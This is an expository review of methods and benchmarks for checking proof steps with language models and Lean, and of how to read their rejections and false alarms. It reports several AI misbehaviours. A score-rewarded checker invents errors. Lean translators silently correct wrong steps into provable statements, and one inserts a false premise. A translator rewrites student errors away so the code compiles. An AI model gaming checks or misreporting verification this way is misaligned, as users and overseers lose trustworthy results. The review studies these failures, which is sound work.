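Prompting often reduced one kind of error but increased the other. Telling Qwen to answer "unknown" if uncertain halved its over-closure but more than doubled its under-closure. A second look at its answers shifted Qwen's errors further in the same direction, but made Gemma more inclined to say "no". After the second look, Qwen gave few wrong noes but missed 42% of the justified ones, so measuring only wrong noes would make it look like an excellent checker.

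Reasoning improved the total scores of all three models but made them worse on some kinds of evidence. Qwen became better at recognizing complete evidence but worse at noticing when evidence covered the wrong scope. Some items mention a complete source without showing that the listed facts come from it. On those items, adding step-by-step reasoning lowered Haiku's score by 37 percentage points when it had to fill in a form about the coverage.

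On the form, the models recorded the scope of the question, the scope of the evidence, and whether the evidence was complete for the question. In 45% to 72% of the wrong forms, depending on the model, the first faulty entry was the scope of the evidence, so the error came before the model drew any conclusion from the source.

These models are small, and CROWN-QA doesn't show how the strongest ones would do, but the trade-off also appears in larger models. In *When Verification Fails*, Liu, Rao and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 3.0 Flash check scientific claims under instructions that ranged from strict (accept only claims with full support) to loose (accept any claim the evidence doesn't contradict). Under stricter instructions, it rejected more bad claims but also more good ones, and the results all lay along one curve. Claude Sonnet 4.5's results lay on the same curve, so the apparent difference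 in ability between the two models was mostly a difference in strictness.

### Testing a checker before relying on it

A question about a negated condition should offer "unknown" as a third answer. Otherwise "no" covers both claims the source contradicts and claims it doesn't settle, and one group can be far larger than the other. *LLMpedia* (Saeed and Razniewski, 2026) used three verdicts to check encyclopedia articles by GPT-5 mini against Wikipedia. Wikipedia supported 68.4% of the claims, contradicted 1.2% and didn't settle the remaining 30.5%. With only "supported" and "not supported", nearly a third of the claims would have looked false. Even with three verdicts, the judging model labeled too many claims as contradicted. In a balanced sample of 99 claims, it marked 33 as refuted, while a human annotator marked 24.

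The third answer has a drawback, because "unknown" can mean two things. *Compositional Consistency-Guided Decoding for Three-Way Logical Question Answering* (2026) separates cases where neither the statement nor its negation follows from cases where one does follow but the model is uncertain. Answering "unknown" whenever there is doubt mixes up the two kinds of case. *An Experimental Study of Hybrid Retrieval, NLI and Open-source LLMs* (2026) did this when it paired language models with a second checker and returned "not enough evidence" whenever the two disagreed. For Qwen3, this corrected 11 wrong verdicts and overrode 133 right ones.

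The question should also include the world assumption, for example "These are all the facts and rules, and anything they don't prove is false" or "These are some of the facts and rules, and anything they neither prove nor disprove is unknown". If the theory has loops, the question also needs to specify which of the four readings to use.

Stating the assumption doesn't guarantee that the checker will apply it. *ClosureBench* (Belardinelli, Corradini and Leonesi, 2026) tests six models on 320 small scenarios under three assumptions: open world, closed world, and a local version in which only the listed properties are complete. In one scenario, a service may go live if it has passed its tests and has approval, and the record doesn't mention approval. The claim that the service may go live is unknown in the open world and false in the closed world. It is also false in the local version if "may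 go live" is on the list of complete properties.

DeepSeek V4 Pro got 94% of the individual questions right, but it got all three versions right in only 77% of the 192 scenarios where the answer depends on the assumption. Its mistakes under the local version were the opposite of the main trend in CROWN-QA. It never closed a property that should have stayed open, but it was right only 62% of the time when a listed property made the answer false. Models with this fault often answered "unknown" in those cases. Llama 4 Maverick, an older model, got all three versions right in 99% of the 192 scenarios. Evidently, a model's general strength and its results on a different test don't predict this skill well.

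The remaining option is to test the checker itself on matched pairs that differ only in coverage. Belardinelli and colleagues found that a fixed policy for missing information scored up to 90% on individual questions without getting any of the 192 scenarios entirely right, so a pair should count as passed only if both answers are right. The pairs should resemble the material that the checker will see, including incomplete sources that aren't labeled as incomplete, and some should repeat the same rules in a different order. It also helps to ask about both a statement and its negation. In an open world, a checker that answers "false" to both "Erin is kind" and "Erin is not kind" is treating missing support as falsity. The number of pairs also matters, because a checker that passes 60 in a row could still be failing about one in twenty.

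## What a failed check says about a step

An unverified proof is "not necessarily wrong", Tafjord and colleagues write about ProofWriter's checks. A failed check shows only that the checker didn't confirm the step, which can happen for very different reasons:

| Cause | Example | Evidence that points to it |
|---|---|---|
| The conclusion is false | "9 is odd and greater than 1, so 9 is prime" | A disproof of the conclusion (9 = 3 × 3) |
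| The conclusion is true but doesn't follow as written | "7 is odd and greater than 1, so 7 is prime" | A parallel case where the premises hold and the conclusion fails, such as 9 |
| The step leaves out a premise | "Charlie is big, so by rule 18 Charlie is quiet", in a proof that has already shown that Charlie is young | The step passes once the question includes the premise |
| The proof relies on an unstated convention | "*n* is a natural number, so *n* is at least 1", in a field where the natural numbers start at 1 | The step passes once the question states the convention |
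| The checker makes a mistake | A "no" to "Charlie is kind, so by rule 12 Charlie is young" | A derivation that another person or program can confirm |
| The effort runs out | "2⁶¹ − 1 is prime", which is true, put to a checker that tries divisors one by one and gives up | No specific objection, and the step passes with more time or in smaller pieces |

Nothing is wrong with the steps in the last two rows. A check in Lean can also fail because somebody translated the step badly.

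To tell the causes of a failed check apart, you can add a premise, state a convention, allow more time or try another model, making only one change before asking again. A pass after such a change doesn't prove the step is correct, because a false premise can make a bad step pass too. Someone still has to find any added premise elsewhere in the proof or in a reliable source.

ProofWriter can help find what is missing. Tafjord and colleagues trained a version for abduction, which lists every fact that would by itself make an unprovable statement provable. Given only "Charlie is big" and rule 18, the missing fact for "Charlie is quiet" is "Charlie is young". If the rest of the proof establishes that fact, the step only needs to cite it; otherwise, the step has a gap. On open-world theories, the model produced exactly the right list about 94% of the time. On the deeper test set, it found 99%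 of the missing facts that completed a one-rule proof but only 78% of those that completed a five-rule proof, so the method suits single steps best.

### Why a refutation needs a specific error

Calling a step wrong because the checker couldn't confirm it is negation as failure. The inference is sound only if the checker would find a derivation whenever one exists, and no language model comes close to that in research mathematics. A counterexample refutes a step however good or bad the checker is, as the set {1, −2} does for the Olympiad lemma about signs.

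The same caution applies to steps that pass a check. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026), which describes a way of doing economic theory with AI agents, points out that when a checker fails to refute a claim, this shows only that the attempts it made didn't work. For example, *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (Nie, Ye and colleagues, 2026) describes a mistake in an early version of a proof of the Manin constant conjecture, a problem in number theory that had been open for over 50 years. The human reviewers missed the mistake, and so did recent Claude and GPT models over 12 rounds of review.

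An objection can be specific and still be wrong. *Theorist Toolbox* treats every objection as a lead for a person to follow up, because the checker often flags mismatched conventions or requires more generality than the result needs. Training can make this worse. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) explains that a checker rewarded only for predicting the experts' score can receive the full reward on a flawed proof while inventing errors. The remedy was to train another model to judge whether the reported errors exist and whether they justify the score. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) similarly tests whether a checker given a wrong proof finds the first fatal error that experts marked, and whether it also objects to sound steps.

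Judging a named error seems to be easier than judging a whole proof. Nie and colleagues built a system, OSVerify, that separates finding errors from judging them. One model call looks for possible errors, first in the whole solution and then in smaller and smaller parts. Other calls are each given the full solution and one alleged error, and label the error "not real", "minor" or "substantial". Only a substantial error counts towards rejection. On solutions to First Proof problems, the researchers measured how well scores from the model gpt-oss-120b separated good cases from bad ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The result was 0.68 for whole solutions and 0.90 for alleged errors. The gap is large, but it isn't a pure measure of difficulty because the two figures describe different sets of cases.

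The "minor" label matters because a real error in a step may do little harm to the result. OSVerify found nontrivial mistakes in all 11 OpenAI preprints the researchers gave it, and experts confirmed the mistakes, but the main conclusions all held after revision.

### Open, verified and flawed

Sun builds the distinction between unverified and refuted steps into the checking procedure. The model keeps a file for each step, and every step starts as "open". The model then works through a loop:

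1. Pick the most critical open step and write out its derivation in detail, keeping the author's route.
2. Enter every outside result in a ledger, with its exact statement, a proof or precise source, and a note on why it applies here.
3. Mark the step "verified" if the derivation is complete and every entry it uses has support. If an entry lacks support, the step stays open.
4. If the step contains several inferences, replace it with smaller steps, each open.
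5. Mark a step "flawed" only with an explicit flaw witness. This can be a false statement, an invalid inference from the written premises, a contradiction with something already verified, or a misapplied theorem.
6. Re-examine each alleged flaw under a separate prompt, and reopen the step if the witness doesn't hold up.

The prompts make "open" the default when a step doesn't pass. They also tell the model to reconsider steps that have stayed open since the beginning, in case they contain a flaw.

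A run on 7B, one of the First Proof solutions, shows why it is useful to split steps and re-examine alleged flaws. The model split a late step that combined two claims about K-theory, a branch of topology, and then found that most of the other open steps depended on just two missing results. It marked one step as flawed because a published theorem seemed to contradict the formula in it. When it re-examined the step, it found that the theorem was about a different construction, so it marked the step as open again. The model then found support for both missing results, and the remaining steps followed. If it had treated the alleged flaw as final, the run would have rejected a valid proof.

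The procedure accepts a proof when every step is verified and rejects it when the second look confirms a flaw. It also rejects a proof if the model resumes work five times in a row without verifying or splitting an open step. Steps have three possible states but finished proofs have only two, so a proof with an unsettled step gets the same verdict as one with a confirmed error. This is awkward because Sun insists that failing to settle a difficult step doesn't make it flawed.

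The rule makes sense for a system whose main goal is to avoid accepting bad proofs, which is Sun's stated priority, but it makes rejections harder to interpret. Someone who reads only the final verdict can't tell whether the model found an error or just couldn't verify a step, so the verdict should include the status of each step.

### The test on 21 First Proof solutions

Sun tested the procedure on 11 valid and 10 invalid proofs. Nine of the valid proofs came from Aletheia, a Google DeepMind research agent that ran in two versions, A and B, so 7B is version B's answer to problem 7. The other two came from OpenAI. Eight of the invalid proofs came from the First Proof repository, where the organizers' comments identify clear errors. Sun added Aletheia's 7A and OpenAI's proof for problem 2, which OpenAI had at first thought was probably correct.

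The labels are good but not official, because the organizers didn't grade the solutions to the first batch (*First Proof Second Batch*, 2026). For the Aletheia proofs, Sun relied on *Aletheia tackles FirstProof autonomously* (2026), for which Feng, Jung and colleagues asked at least two mathematicians about each problem. Some of these mathematicians were partly affiliated with Google. The experts all agreed about eight of the nine proofs. On the ninth, 8B, five of the seven experts called the proof correct, and the other two thought it incomplete because it lacked detail. Nobody reported an error. So even the human labels include a dispute over whether an unfilled gap should count against a proof.

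All four methods in the test used versions of GPT-5.4. The figures are averages over three runs:

| Method | Valid proofs accepted (of 11) | Invalid proofs rejected (of 10) | Correct verdicts (of 21) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole proof, plain prompt | 8.33 | 7.67 | 16 |
| Whole proof, told to be strict and read every sentence | 7.33 | 8 | 15.33 |
| Each sentence judged in turn | 9 | 9 | 18 |
| Sun's procedure | 8 | 10 | 18 |

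Telling the model that read whole proofs to be strict didn't help. It found slightly more of the errors but rejected one more valid proof on average. Only Sun's procedure caught every invalid proof, and it gave the same verdicts in all three runs.

The comparison gives little evidence about whether the flaw witness itself helps, because the prompts for the sentence-by-sentence method also use the three states, require a witness and include the second look. They lack the detailed record of where each premise comes from, but the two methods still tied at 18 correct verdicts.

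Sun examined 7A further because all three simpler methods had accepted it. Problem 7 concerns certain infinite groups, called lattices, that contain an element of order 2. It asks whether such a group can be the fundamental group, or group of loops, of a particular kind of compact manifold. Proof 7A correctly answers no, but it assumes that a version of the Euler characteristic, a number attached to a space, always doubles when one passes to a two-sheeted covering. This assumption is unjustified without extra finiteness conditions.

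Sun cut 7A down to its first argument and ran the procedure on it ten more times. Nine runs rejected the proof and one marked the bad step as verified. The reason given for a "flawed" verdict was also poor. It was that the doubling claim contradicted other statements in the proof, but 7A is a proof by contradiction, so it is supposed to reach a contradiction. Counting correct verdicts would miss this problem, because the model had picked out the right step with a witness that didn't refute it. The second look apparently let the witness stand.

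### The valid proofs it rejected

The three rejected valid proofs were 7B, 10A and 10B. Proof 7B failed because Sun's model lacked the information that specialists assume the group is linear (representable by matrices). The proof needs this assumption because it starts from Selberg's lemma, which applies to finitely generated linear groups. The rest of the proof depends on the large subgroup without elements of finite order that the lemma provides. In the problem, however, the group is only a lattice in "a real semi-simple group", and such a lattice need not be linear under the general definition.

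Before the successful run on 7B, Sun supplied both the linearity assumption and a sketch of the reference solution, so we can't tell whether the assumption alone would have been enough.

Problem 10 is to find a fast way to solve a large system of equations built from a kernel matrix *K*, a table of similarities between data points. Proof 10B speeds up the calculation by dividing by the entries of another array, *D*. In the problem, *K* is positive semidefinite, so its diagonal can contain zeros. If *K* is the 2 × 2 matrix with rows (1, 0) and (0, 0), for example, the entries of *D* for the second row are sums of products that each contain a zero, so the method divides by zero.

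The checker had found a real counterexample to the proof as written. Sun explains that experts assume, without saying so, that the kernels used in practice have positive diagonals. The objection disappears once that condition is added. Both experts whom Feng and colleagues consulted called 10A and 10B correct, but "correct" in their evaluation meant publishable after minor revisions. A referee might well ask for the extra condition and still recommend the paper. Whether this rejection was a false alarm therefore depends on how literally one reads the problem, and a checker needs instructions on how literally to read it before it starts.

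### A plain prompt that got everything right

Sun also reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro judged all 21 proofs correctly when asked only to find any flaws or nontrivial gaps. This seems to beat the step-by-step procedure.

Sun doesn't accept that conclusion, because Gemini may have learned from First Proof material on the internet. The organizers' solutions and comments have been public since February 13, 2026 (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, *First Proof*, 2026). A model that recognizes the official approach might approve a proof without checking its details. In addition, most of the valid proofs came from an agent that runs on Gemini models, and models tend to judge work from their own family leniently.

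Leakage is a concern for other models as well as Gemini. Sun discarded runs of the main experiment whose logs mentioned First Proof, but nobody can tell from a log what a model saw in training. Possible leakage is a reason to distrust both results, but it isn't evidence that the plain prompt is worse. A fair comparison would need proofs of new problems.

### How likely is a rejected proof to be wrong?

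Sun's procedure rejected 13 proofs, and 10 of them (77%) were invalid. That percentage depends on the mix of proofs in the test, almost half of which were invalid, so it may not hold for other sets of proofs.

Suppose only one proof in ten is invalid, and the procedure makes errors at the same rates as before. Out of 1,000 proofs, 100 are invalid, and the procedure rejects all of them. The other 900 are valid, and it rejects 3 in 11 of those, or about 245. Only 100 of the roughly 345 rejected proofs, or 29%, are invalid, so a rejected proof is probably valid.

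In general, let *r* be the share of proofs that are invalid, *s* the share of invalid proofs that the checker rejects, and *f* the share of valid proofs that it rejects. Then the probability that a rejected proof is wrong is

*rs* / (*rs* + (1 − *r*)*f*).

With *s* = 1 and *f* = 3/11, the result changes a great deal with *r*:

| Share of proofs that are invalid | Chance that a rejected proof is wrong |
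|---|---|
| 10% | 29% |
| 33% | 65% |
| 48% (Sun's test) | 77% |
| 90% | 97% |

The 33% row roughly matches one real case. *ProofCouncil* (2026) describes an AI system that submitted nine proofs in the second round of First Proof. Expert referees judged six of them correct up to minor revisions. But the share varies with the system and the difficulty of the problems, and users will often have to guess it.

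When most proofs are valid, false alarms affect the reliability of a rejection more than missed errors do. If one proof in ten were invalid, about 35% of the cruder sentence-by-sentence method's rejections would be correct. That is slightly more than for Sun's procedure, even though the cruder method missed an invalid proof.

All of these figures rest on a very small sample. With 3 false alarms among 11 valid proofs, the 95% confidence interval for the false-alarm rate runs from about 6% to 61%. If one proof in ten is invalid, the chance that a rejected proof is wrong could then be from 15% to 65%, even assuming the procedure catches every invalid proof. The true uncertainty is greater because the 11 valid proofs cover only eight problems, and two of the three false alarms concern the same one. Sun also chose proofs with clear labels, while a real collection would include many borderline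 cases.

By the same arithmetic, a rejection is weaker evidence of an error when it applies to a single step, because most steps in a generated proof are right. Arkoudas and Batzoglou found logical errors in 0.9% of the lines that GPT-5.2 wrote. If a checker caught all of these errors and wrongly rejected only one correct line in a hundred, slightly more than half of the lines it rejected would still be correct. A "no" from even a very good checker is therefore often only a reason to look at the step again.

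### Turning down a proof without calling it wrong

There is a good case for rejecting whatever remains unproved. In mathematics, the author has the burden of proof, and a journal doesn't need a counterexample to turn down a paper with a gap. Later work may build on an accepted result, so accepting a bad proof can do far more harm than a delay.

*Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline* (2025) follows this policy. Its checker sorts the problems it finds in a solution into critical errors and justification gaps, and the system accepts the solution only if it passes five checks in a row. The paper gives no error rates, but it describes the checker as seldom missing a critical error. An error that the checker reports as critical may not be, though the passage nearly always needs some revision. Strictness does little harm here, because the system can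 revise the solution or write another.

Rejecting a proof can be the right choice even when the proof is probably valid. In the 29% case, accepting the proof carries a 29% chance of endorsing an error, and rejecting it carries a 71% chance of losing a good proof. Rejection is better if endorsing an error is more than about two and a half times as bad as losing a good proof, which may well be true for a lemma that other people will rely on. Choosing to reject the proof doesn't change the 29% probability that it is wrong.

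Nie and colleagues make the opposite choice for hard open problems, where a system may produce many bad attempts for each good one. They limit the share of valid proofs that the checker may reject and try to reject as many invalid ones as possible. If one attempt in ten is valid, an expert without a checker has to read ten attempts for each valid one. In tests on First Proof solutions with a 5% limit, voting among repeated judgments of each whole solution rejected 36% of the invalid ones, which would reduce the expert's reading to about seven attempts. OSVerify rejected 58%, which would reduce it to about five. Both percentages are probably optimistic because the researchers chose the rejection thresholds using the same proofs they tested on.

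With so many bad attempts, about 99% of OSVerify's rejections would be correct. The researchers still limit false alarms because a wrongly rejected proof might be the only solution anyone has found. How strict to be therefore depends both on how likely a rejection is to be right and on how much harm comes from rejecting a correct proof or accepting a wrong one.

Whatever the policy, the record should give the reason for a rejection. Similarly, Barkallah and colleagues require their system to quote the passage in the original proof that supplies the missing reasoning before it dismisses an objection as a product of the rewriting. The record could read "step 14 open, no source found for the lemma" or "step 14 flawed, fails for this matrix". The author can respond to the first with a citation and to the second with a correction or an extra condition.

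Feng and colleagues had to make such a decision about 7B. The proof arrived shortly before the deadline, and the team lacked the expertise to validate it in time. They guessed from experience with similarly complex solutions that it was wrong and recorded it as "Incorrect?". All three experts who later assessed it judged it correct. It was reasonable not to endorse the proof that evening, but "not yet checked" would have been a more accurate label.

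## Checking steps with a formal proof assistant

With a proof assistant such as Lean, a language model no longer has to judge whether a step is valid. Somebody, usually a model, writes the step as a theorem in Lean's language and adds a formal proof, which Lean then checks mechanically. Here is the step from "Charlie is kind" to "Charlie is young":

```
theorem charlie_is_young (Person : Type) (Kind Young : Person → Prop)
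    (charlie : Person) (h1 : Kind charlie) (h2 : ∀ x, Kind x → Young x) :
    Young charlie := h2 charlie h1
```

The premises are h1 ("Charlie is kind") and h2 ("anyone kind is young"). The conclusion comes just before `:=` and the proof just after it. If Lean accepts the proof, the conclusion follows from these premises, unless Lean has a bug.

But Lean never receives the English sentence. If the translator had written `Kind charlie` as the conclusion, Lean would have accepted the proof `h1`, which has nothing to do with whether Charlie is young. If the translator had left out `h1`, Lean would have rejected the proof, although the original step is right.

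### Correct proofs of the wrong statement

Translators change the meaning of wrong steps surprisingly often. Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues (2026), in *FaithformBench*, took 12,784 steps from correct solutions to mathematics problems and had GPT-5.2 introduce a small error into each. Eight models then translated both versions into Lean. A faithful translation of a wrong step should be impossible to prove, but many of the translations were provable:

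- "2 × 54 = 118" became the true statement that 2 × 54 = 108.
- The claim that a line segment is 12 units long (it is 13) became "12 = 12".
- A problem had a real number *x* with 3ˣ = 5, and the wrong step claimed that 3ˣ⁺² = 51 instead of 45. The translator made *x* a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, so the premises became contradictory and anything followed from them.
- Claude Opus 4.7 added a wrong equation to the premises, where it served as its own proof.

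Cornish and colleagues call this silent correction. All four small models trained specifically to write Lean did it often, and the one that handled correct steps best did it most. This makes sense if their training rewarded provable output. The four general-purpose models did it much less, but their prompt explicitly told them not to correct errors.

Someone therefore has to compare the formal statement with the original. *Beyond the Library* (2026) has a model translate the Lean code back into words and look for differences, while *SymDiag* (2026) compares two translations of the same step. *(Auto)formalization is supposed to be easy* (2026) recommends approving the target statements before the formal work begins. It also warns that Lean can build a project containing `sorry`, a placeholder for a missing proof, so a successful build doesn't guarantee that every proof is complete.

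### Rejection and refutation

Lean can reject a step because the mathematics is wrong, the translation into Lean is inaccurate, the syntax is invalid, the library lacks a needed result, or the search for a proof fails. Only an error in the mathematics makes the step itself wrong. *MathAdv* (2026) reports that models also invent names of library results. Lean then rejects the proof even if the idea behind it is reasonable.

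After rejecting an attempted proof, Lean often accepts a different proof of the same theorem. In *VERITAS* (2026), a second phase of search proved 37 of 69 theorems that Claude Haiku 5.5 had failed to prove, and 53 of 95 that GPT-6 Luna had failed to prove. An automatic tool completed 7 of the 37 proofs and 21 of the 53 by repairing a single step in each.

To refute a step in Lean, one has to prove its negation. Take the claim that if *a* > *b* and *b* > *c*, then *c* > *a*, for all real numbers. Its negation is that some numbers satisfy both premises but not the conclusion, and 3, 2 and 1 do. Cornish and colleagues had a prover attempt both the statement and its negation, which gives four possible labels:

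- **AF-Fail:** the translator produced no usable Lean statement ("AF" stands for autoformalization).
- **Proved:** the prover found a proof of the statement.
- **Refuted:** the prover found a proof of the negation.
- **Inconclusive:** the prover found neither.

Even "refuted" applies only to the formal statement. One correct step was that *a*³ + *b*³ + *c*³ = 3, where *a*, *b* and *c* were the roots of *x*³ + 3*x* − 1. The translator kept the condition that *abc* = 1 but dropped the condition that *a*, *b* and *c* were the roots. The prover then refuted the formal statement with the values 1, −1 and −1, which have a product of 1 but cubes that add up to −1.

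*ProofFlow* (2025) therefore scores the faithfulness of the translation before it looks for the source of a failure. If the score is high enough, the system tries to prove the statement and then its negation. If both attempts fail, it attributes the failure to the prover. This is a guess because the statement could still be false, so "inconclusive" is the safer label.

### What went wrong in 439 steps

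Ansari and Liza (2026) give a full count of such outcomes in *Verifying Human-Written Reasoning References*. They checked proofs written by people, using Z3, an automatic logic solver, instead of Lean. Each step cited its premises, and o3-mini translated its conclusion into formal logic. Z3 then looked for a case in which the cited premises were true and the conclusion false. If a step failed this test, they repeated the test with all the premises of the problem.

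| Outcome | Steps |
|---|---|
| Follows from the cited premises | 1,075 |
| Follows only from the full set of premises | 191 |
| Doesn't follow from the full set | 39 |
| No usable translation | 143 |
| Translated but not tested, mostly because a cited step was missing | 66 |
| Total | 1,514 |

The first test failed 439 steps. In most of those that Z3 rejected, the only problem was incomplete citations. For example, one step concluded that some German politician had belonged to two parliaments, but cited only the premise about the man's memberships and not the premise that he was a German politician.

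Ansari and Liza examined the 39 remaining rejections by hand. They attributed 21 to faulty reasoning, 11 to the translation and 7 to errors in the formulas that came with the dataset. So they traced about 5% of the 439 failures to faulty reasoning. The real share could be higher, because some of the untranslated steps may be wrong too.

In a sample of 50 accepted steps, 46 were translated faithfully. Three of the other four translations made a stronger claim than the original, and one changed the meaning by misusing a symbol. The researchers also made sure that no step passed merely because its premises contradicted each other. But they had already excluded many problems that were hard to formalize. Of 763 problems with readable formulas, they excluded 354 because the formal premises didn't support the official answer.

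### LeanPRM: using Lean to label ordinary proofs

Lean can also help train checkers that read ordinary prose. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues did this with LeanPRM, a collection of proofs with a correctness label on every step and no human annotation. They produced it as follows:

1. A Claude model receives a theorem and writes a proof, pairing each sentence with a line of Lean. It never sees Lean's response, so it can't go back and remove its mistakes.
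2. Lean checks the formal proof. If the proof passes and a second model finds that the prose matches it, every step gets the label "correct".
3. If the proof fails, the second model reads the error message and decides whether the mathematics or only the Lean code is at fault. It may try once to repair the code, and the repair counts only if Lean then accepts the whole proof.
4. If the mathematics is at fault, the steps before the first failure get the label "correct". The failing step and all later ones get "incorrect".

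A step can therefore have a label without having its own Lean verdict. One proof had to show that for every bound *N*, there is a number larger than *N* with a certain divisibility property. It used the number 1, which isn't larger than every *N*, so Lean rejected that step. The next step stated that 1 divides 1, which is true, but it also got the label "incorrect" because it came after the error.

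The finished collection has 10,634 proofs, 6,370 correct and 4,264 incorrect, with 152,005 labeled steps.

#### How often the filter errs

The second model is allowed to correct punctuation, names and type annotations. It is not allowed to switch to a different Lean command or add a hint, since that could also repair the mathematics. A sound step with an inadequate Lean command therefore fits none of the available verdicts well, and the model often marked such a step as an error.

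This happened in a proof that 2ᵈ − 1 divides 2ⁿ − 1 whenever *d* divides *n*. The proof used the true fact that *x* − *y* divides *x*ᵐ − *y*ᵐ, but the Lean line cited it in a form the installed library didn't accept. The second model classified the failure as "theorem misapplication", and the sound step counted as wrong.

To measure such mistakes, the researchers had Claude Opus 5 judge proofs without seeing their labels. It disputed 1 of 52 proofs labeled correct, but found no error in 20 of 47 labeled incorrect. A second audit examined individual flagged steps, grouped by error type. The labeling model had ten types available, six for mathematical errors and four for problems with the formalization. In each of the four formalization types, Opus judged between 77% and 93% of the flagged steps to be sound. The researchers then removed every proof whose first failure was of one of these four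 types, which was more than a third of the proofs labeled incorrect.

This helped, but many bad labels probably remain. The two largest mathematical types make up about half of the errors left, and in each the judge found 13 of 30 steps sound. If the audit is right, at least a fifth of the proofs labeled incorrect have a sound step marked as their first error, and the labels on all their later steps are also suspect. The audit is only a rough guide, because the samples are small and the judge belongs to the same family as the models that wrote the proofs.

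#### What training on the labels achieved

Even with these errors, the labels were useful for training. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, on LeanPRM. For comparison, they gave another copy the same amount of training on PRM800K, a collection with about 800,000 human labels on steps in solutions to mathematics problems. The scores below are out of 100, but each test uses its own measure:

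| Test | Before training | Trained on LeanPRM | Trained on PRM800K |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeanPRM-Bench | 48.2 | 74.7 | 60.3 |
| Hard2Verify | 37.1 | 72.8 | 63.1 |
| IMO-GradingBench | 53.8 | 66.4 | 57.0 |
| PRMBench | 42.5 | 47.4 | 43.3 |
| ProcessBench | 74.3 | 74.9 | 83.0 |

The results on the four outside tests matter most, because LeanPRM-Bench was made by the same procedure as the training data, and a model can score higher on it by learning that procedure's conventions. LeanPRM training did better on three of the four. The exception was ProcessBench, where a missing justification is an error only if it affects the solution's validity, but LeanPRM's labels are stricter. The researchers suspect that this difference explains most of the gap, but they haven't tested it.

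The practical gain was smaller when the trained model had to choose the best of 16 proofs of an Olympiad-level problem. It picked a correct one 35.9% of the time, compared with 32.4% for a random choice. It also isn't clear how much Lean contributed to the improvement, because the researchers didn't train a model on the same proofs with labels from a language model for comparison.

### LeanSide: checking students' proofs

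In LeanPRM, the model that writes the proof also writes the Lean code. *LeanSide* (Guo, Kothari and colleagues, 2026) addresses the harder task of checking proofs by people who don't know Lean. The system turns each claim in a student's proof into a Lean statement and has a model try to prove it, with help from a prepared library of lemmas. Another model then explains the result in ordinary language.

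The researchers collected 137 proofs in 23 sessions with students from a linear algebra course. Experts judged 56 to be fully correct, 57 to contain an error and 24 to be correct as far as they went but incomplete. LeanSide rarely passed a wrong or incomplete proof, but it marked 11 of the 56 correct proofs as containing an error and another 4 as incomplete, so it rejected more than a quarter of the correct proofs.

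The system looks much better when one counts single steps. Among the 1,020 correct steps that it translated faithfully, it rejected 40, or about 4%. Guo and colleagues found two main causes:

- **Missing lemmas.** The researchers built the library around the expected solutions. If a student took an unusual route or stated a true but irrelevant fact, the library often had nothing suitable, and the model couldn't prove the claim without it. They had chosen fast models so that students wouldn't have to wait, and they expect stronger ones to do better.
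- **Undeclared types.** A student might write *P* = *U*Σ*V* without saying that the letters stand for matrices or giving their dimensions. A human reader would know from the context, but the system could treat them as ordinary real numbers.

Of the 117 wrong steps, the system translated 95 faithfully, and only one of those passed. The system doesn't check restatements of known facts, and it had taken this step for one.

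The translation changed the meaning of the other 22. A typical student mistake was to leave out a transpose and so multiply matrices whose dimensions don't match. Lean's type checker rejects any statement containing such a product. The translator retried until the statement compiled, so it put the transpose back in and removed the error that the system was supposed to find.

Because LeanSide shows students its interpretation of each step, some of them noticed that it differed from what they had written and corrected their mistake. But LeanSide marked steps that passed in green, and students usually looked first at the steps with error messages. In three cases, they overlooked a step that LeanSide had changed and spent time on unproductive revisions.

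### VeryTrace: a different check for each type of step

Some steps are easy to check by machine, while others are hard even to formalize. Zhong, Tanriverdi and colleagues (2026), in *VeryTrace*, therefore have a model translate a solution into a simple structured language, in which the type of a step determines how the system checks it:

| Type | Content | Check |
|---|---|---|
| COMPUTE | A calculation | A program evaluates the expression and compares the result |
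| ASSUME | A premise from the problem | A model judges whether it agrees with the problem |
| DEDUCE | An inference | A model judges whether the conclusion follows from the cited premises by the named rule |
| CONCLUDE | The final answer | A model judges whether it follows from the earlier claims |

For example, the model in Ought's tutorial was unsure about the step "96/16 = 6". This would be a COMPUTE step, so a program would do the division. A program also checks that each step cites only earlier ones, and tests any constraint that has a formula, such as a rule that a robot must never enter a certain square.

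VeryTrace also guards against silent correction by having a model list the problem's facts and constraints before it sees the solution. Otherwise, the model might leave out a constraint that the solution violates.

How much a program can check depends on the subject. It handled 80.7% of the computation checks on problems from the AIME, a mathematics competition, but only 2.8% on stories about family relationships. In a separate test on grade-school mathematics, VeryTrace accepted 9.7% of the flawed solutions and rejected 11.4% of the correct ones. Exact arithmetic doesn't prevent such mistakes when models still do the translation and judge the inferences.

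The program checks do seem to help with longer tasks. VeryTrace sends the errors it finds back to the model that wrote the solution, which can revise it. With the program checks, this process solved 82 of 100 large robot-planning problems, compared with 77 when a model did all the checking. On medium-sized problems the figures were 91 and 84, and on small ones 98 and 99. On the AIME the program checks raised the score from 25 to 27 out of 30, a difference too small to mean much.

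## From verdicts on steps to a verdict on the proof

The usual rule is that a proof passes only if every step passes. Pandit and colleagues grade whole solutions this way in Hard2Verify, and Sun's procedure uses the same rule. The rule is strict because a single wrong step can leave the conclusion unsupported.

The verdict on a proof should depend only on the steps that its conclusion needs. A proof that Charlie is quiet would still succeed if it also contained an unsupported remark that Dave is quiet. Sun's procedure likewise accepts a text with several proofs if every step of at least one proof passes. A step can also be valid while relying on an intermediate conclusion that is still open. Sun has the model flag such reasoning as "conditionally closed", because it holds only if the open step does.

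### How small error rates add up

Suppose a checker wrongly rejects a share *f* of correct steps, and its errors are independent. It then rejects a correct proof of *n* steps with probability 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ. With *f* = 2% and *n* = 30, that is 1 − 0.98³⁰, or about 45%.

| False alarms per correct step | 3 steps | 10 steps | 30 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.3% | 1% | 3% | 10% |
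| 1% | 3% | 10% | 26% | 63% |
| 2% | 6% | 18% | 45% | 87% |
| 5% | 14% | 40% | 79% | 99% |

To reject no more than 5% of correct 30-step proofs, the checker could wrongly reject only about one correct step in 600.

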